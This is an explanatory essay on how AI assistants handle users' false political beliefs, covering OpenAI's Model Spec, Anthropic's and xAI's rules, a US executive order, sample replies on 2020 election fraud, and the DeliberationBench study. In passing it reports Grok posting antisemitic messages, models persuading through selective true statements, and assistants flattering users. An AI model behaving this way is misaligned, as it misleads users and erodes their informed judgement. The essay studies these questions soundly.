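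In one of OpenAI's examples, a user remarks that the Earth is flat. The assistant replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere and asks why the user brought it up. If the user answers that the horizon looks flat, the assistant explains why and adds evidence, such as that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If the user simply insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant says that it isn't there to persuade them and drops the subject.

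These rules have exceptions. Users can ask for persuasion, so a model should argue for taxes if someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also tell a model to argue from one political viewpoint, and OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know this. Explicit instructions can even override the default rule against lying, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. The Model Spec therefore requires truthfulness less strictly in other companies' products than in ChatGPT, where OpenAI does not let outside developers introduce biases that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

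OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision that groups the rules under five values. Honesty and human agency matter most here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the first as being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of, and the second as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

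林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a news report from Taiwan, that objectivity is still a strong default in OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Users may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they would like. This rule seems meant to prevent effects like the small shift toward users' own parties that researchers found when ChatGPT remembered past conversations.

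In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions line by line and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. The older flat-Earth example has the same weakness. Neither major American party says that the Earth is flat, so the example gives little guidance on a claim that most of a user's friends believe.

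Models also don't always follow the rules. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These figures cover the whole Model Spec, so compliance on political falsehoods could be higher or lower.

### Other companies and the federal government

Anthropic's rules are similar on facts and opinions but differ somewhat on persuasion. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions, much as a doctor or bank clerk wouldn't at work. Claude should present several perspectives where experts or the public lack a consensus, but not pretend that a settled factual question is open. It may influence people's beliefs by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, but not by methods that bypass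 their reasoning. It should also be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once.

OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, since its models should never intend to persuade unless asked to. In practice the two rules would often produce the same reply, because a model that explains why ships disappear hull first is giving evidence whether or not it intends to persuade.

Elon Musk's xAI has published some of the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI withdrew the line about political incorrectness after Grok posted antisemitic messages that month. An instruction about which sources to doubt can affect a model's verdicts, even if it doesn't tell the model to say anything false.

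Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the government moved to make companies measure political bias in the models they sell to it, according to a Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite.

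The order covers federal purchases, not products offered to the public, but a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model. The two principles allow an assistant to say that fraud did not decide the 2020 election, and the truth-seeking principle seems to require it. But officials decide whether a model complies, and they work for a president who has long claimed that he won that election. A company that wants federal contracts might make its assistant vaguer about the election even if nobody tells the company to.

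### Four replies about the 2020 election

Suppose a user writes that the 2020 election was stolen because thousands of dead people voted in Georgia. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Evasive | People have different views about the 2020 election, and it's worth looking at a range of sources. |
| Bare | That's false. Joe Biden won the election. |
| Evidence-based | Georgia officials investigated the claims about thousands of dead voters and confirmed four cases. Biden won the state by 11,779 votes, and a hand count of the paper ballots confirmed his win. Is there anything else that makes you doubt the result? |
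| Campaigning | The same facts, followed by: Republican leaders have been lying to you for years, and you shouldn't vote for them again. |

The evasive reply is true but misleading, since it presents a settled question as open. OpenAI tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a kind of agenda, because it favours whatever account already prevails. There is also some, but only indirect, evidence that vague replies do harm. In the experiment described earlier, which used an early version of ChatGPT, people believed false headlines more when the fact-check was unsure, but the experiment didn't test conversations.

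The bare reply is accurate, and it is enough for a user who only wanted to know the answer. But a bare denial did not make the Republicans in Hopkins and colleagues' study any less sure of their fraud claims. OpenAI's first reply about the flat Earth is nearly as bare, but it ends with a question, which may help by inviting the user to give a reason that the model can then answer.

The evidence-based reply is closest to the dialogues that worked, but the expected effect is small, about 4 points out of 100 in Hopkins and colleagues' second experiment. The user may have other reasons for believing in fraud, so the reply ends by asking about them.

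It is also short. A longer reply with more claims might persuade more people, but it would probably contain more errors. Suppose that each claim a model makes has a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. A reply with three claims then has a 14 percent chance of including at least one falsehood:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive system made 22 claims, and with that many, the chance of at least one false claim is 68 percent. They also estimated that each claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion, which implies that cutting 22 claims to three would reduce persuasion by nearly 6 points, although they measured policy opinions rather than factual beliefs. Experiments can't determine how much persuasion is worth one more false statement, so developers have to decide.

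The campaigning reply uses the same facts to tell the user how to vote. The ballots in Georgia can't settle which party to vote for, because people choose a party for many reasons. The reply also says that Republican leaders lied, which requires evidence about what they believed. OpenAI's rules forbid such a reply unless the user asks for it. It might also be less effective at correcting the false belief, because people are less persuaded by an assistant that seems biased against their party, and a reply that attacks the party gives them a reason to think the assistant is biased.

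None of the experiments described so far compared all four replies among people using an assistant for their own purposes. The case against the campaigning reply is partly inferred from warnings that researchers wrote. The case for the evidence-based reply comes from three-round conversations that people had agreed to have, whereas someone who mentions the election while asking for help with a letter to a county official hasn't agreed to a debate.

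OpenAI advises assistants in such cases to point out the problem briefly and then respect the user's decision. This may leave some false beliefs uncorrected, since a few more exchanges might have changed a reluctant user's mind, but it also avoids annoying people who came for something else. How far an assistant should press depends on manners and rights as much as on effectiveness.

### Informing people openly

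Models can weaken false beliefs by simply offering facts, which makes it easier to justify a rule against persuasion. A company that adopts this rule mostly doesn't have to give up correcting users' false beliefs, although a model that only informs may correct them slightly less well than one told to persuade.

A debunking chatbot can tell users that it aims to persuade them. The dialogues in *Just the facts* still worked when participants knew about this aim, so a company has little to gain from hiding it.

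Checking whether a model is only informing people is harder. A model can try to persuade people using only true statements, as the models that promoted conspiracy theories often did when researchers told them to be truthful. OpenAI's rules cover this in principle, because they count it as lying to deliberately leave out information that would materially change the user's understanding. But every short answer leaves things out. The Georgia reply above doesn't mention that even four ballots from dead people were too many, or that officials elsewhere found other isolated cases of fraud. Those omissions don't change the conclusion about who won, which seems the right test, but a sceptical user might disagree about what is material.

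### Facts, values and equal treatment

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for presenting "both sides" too readily. It argues that a model should instead learn to tell facts from values.

Correcting a political claim takes care when the claim mixes fact with value judgement. One claim in DiGiuseppe and Robison's economics experiment was that the government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does. An assistant can explain how a government's finances differ from a household's and what economists expect spending cuts to do in a recession. But whether the government should accept a deeper recession now to leave less debt to the next generation is partly a value judgement, so an assistant that calls the whole claim false presents an opinion as a correction. The experiment can't show whether people notice or mind the difference, because every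 conversation aimed to bring participants to the economists' full position.

Treating both parties alike means requiring the same kind of evidence whichever side a claim helps. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of something similar, using pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides. Matching pairs of factual claims are harder to find, but the claims that Russia changed vote tallies in 2016 and that fraud decided the 2020 election nearly match. An assistant should be equally direct about both.

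An assistant that treats two parties equally can still correct one more often than the other. Suppose it checks 2,000 claims from each of two invented parties, and 600 of Party A's claims are false compared with 300 of Party B's. If it flags 90 percent of false claims and mistakenly flags 5 percent of true ones, whichever party they come from, it will flag 610 of Party A's claims and 355 of Party B's.

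| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 540 | 270 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 70 | 85 |
| All claims flagged | 610 | 355 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 11% | 24% |

Both parties have reason to complain, even though the assistant applied the same standard to everyone. Party A gets many more flags, and the flags on Party B's claims are about twice as likely to be wrong. To flag both parties equally often, the assistant would have to ignore 255 Party A claims that it would otherwise flag, most of which are false, or flag more of Party B's true claims.

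An assistant that corrects both sides equally often for the sake of appearances would mislead its users about how often each side is wrong. Companies may be tempted to do this anyway, because an assistant that looks biased loses some of its influence. Which kind of equality matters most is a value judgement, but people can reasonably demand that a company say which kind it measures.

### Events that are still unfolding

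In the hours after a shooting, an assistant may have no settled facts to give. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes for its models, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. Suppose that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0, and a confident wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* does better by answering when

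p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*k* = 1), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (*k* = 9), it should be more than 90 percent sure. A cautious developer would choose a high *k* because a false statement about who fired a gun could ruin an innocent person's life, while a developer more worried about rumours spreading unanswered would choose a lower one.

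An assistant can also hedge only the claims that are uncertain. After the shooting at Trump's rally, it could have stated firmly that a gunman had fired, explained which rumours reporters had disproved, and said that nobody yet knew his motive. Gemini's successful conversations about that shooting took a similar approach, though admitting uncertainty may not be why they succeeded.

A vague "it's unclear" could do the opposite, as it did with the false headlines. The phrase might mean that investigators have found nothing to support a rumour, or that they haven't looked yet, and a believer can pick the more encouraging meaning. An assistant can say which one applies in a single sentence.

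### Whether companies should correct people's beliefs

Even if an assistant followed all of these norms, some people would still object to it correcting millions of users. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the main worries about AI influence: it could shift political support toward one side, spread beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth, or undermine people's autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning.

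The autonomy objection is strongest against hidden or manipulative persuasion. It is weaker against a reply that gives checkable evidence and lets the user respond, because someone who changes their mind after weighing the evidence has used their own judgement. Still, people may object to correction they never asked for. A person who asks whether the election was stolen has invited an answer, but the same answer would feel much more like surveillance if it came from a debunking chatbot that a social media company sent to everyone who had posted about fraud.

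A second worry is the concentration of power, which remains even if every correction is polite and accurate. A few companies write the rules for assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that if the company trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

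Concentration also makes mistakes harder to catch. If someone checks a claim with five independent sources, each wrong 10 percent of the time, at least three will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five took their answer from one model with the same error rate, they would all be wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement would make the error look well supported. Real news sources aren't fully independent, but AI could make them even less so.

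The reply to these objections is that an assistant affects beliefs whatever it does. If it helps write the letter about dead voters without comment, the user reads the claim again in polished prose, and repetition alone tends to make a claim feel truer. If it agrees in order to flatter the user, it becomes another source that seems to confirm the claim. OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users this way, saying they exist to help users rather than always agree with them.

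This is a good argument against treating silence as neutral, but it doesn't show that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. A librarian who hands over a misleading book without comment affects the reader, but most people would hold the librarian more responsible for seeking the reader out later to argue about it. Someone could accept that an assistant's silence has consequences and still prefer them to companies routinely trying to change voters' beliefs.

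The objections are weaker when an assistant answers a factual question and gives its evidence, and stronger when it starts the conversation itself, when the question is partly about values, or when nobody outside the company can see the assistant's instructions. Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking dialogues into search engines and social media, which could raise several of these problems at once, depending on whether users choose to start the dialogues.

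### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues propose a way to judge a model's influence without first agreeing on which opinions it should encourage. They compare its effect on opinions with that of deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the participants again. Many people consider this a fair way to change one's mind, so Hewitt and colleagues argue that AI influence is more acceptable if it moves opinions in the same direction as deliberative polling does.

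The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, half of them about AI chatbots and the rest about taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, which acted as a discussion partner and had no instructions to persuade. The others chatted with it about travel.

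Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who talked with a chatbot about travel, so using a chatbot doesn't explain it by itself. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others.

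About 44 percent of people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so they include random noise. Errors as large as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100) would move ratings by an average of about 1.1 points on this scale even if nobody's opinion changed. The comparison with the travel group is therefore better evidence that the models influenced people.

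The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged (up 0.03, p = 0.71). People's opinions also spread out slightly after talking to an AI, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a roomful of opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

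The similarity between the models suggests that no company's model was pushing users in its own direction, at least on these topics in these versions. But it also means that people might not avoid an error that all the models share by choosing another assistant.

A chatbot could raise support for solar power with invented statistics and still move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, so matching the poll doesn't show that a model used fair means. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark. They also point out that a model might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by giving people relevant information that the organisers left out. Choosing deliberation as the standard is a value judgement, which they trace to Western liberal democracy.

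The benchmark is also less useful for false beliefs than for policy opinions. Its proposals concern what the government or AI companies should do, and the researchers left out some of the most heated subjects, including immigration, because the relevant information had changed since the polls. If a group of citizens deliberated carefully and concluded that fraud had decided the 2020 election, they would still be wrong, and an assistant that agreed with them would mislead its users. Deliberation might help the public decide how persistently an assistant should correct people, or whether it should do so unasked, but it can't replace evidence about what happened.
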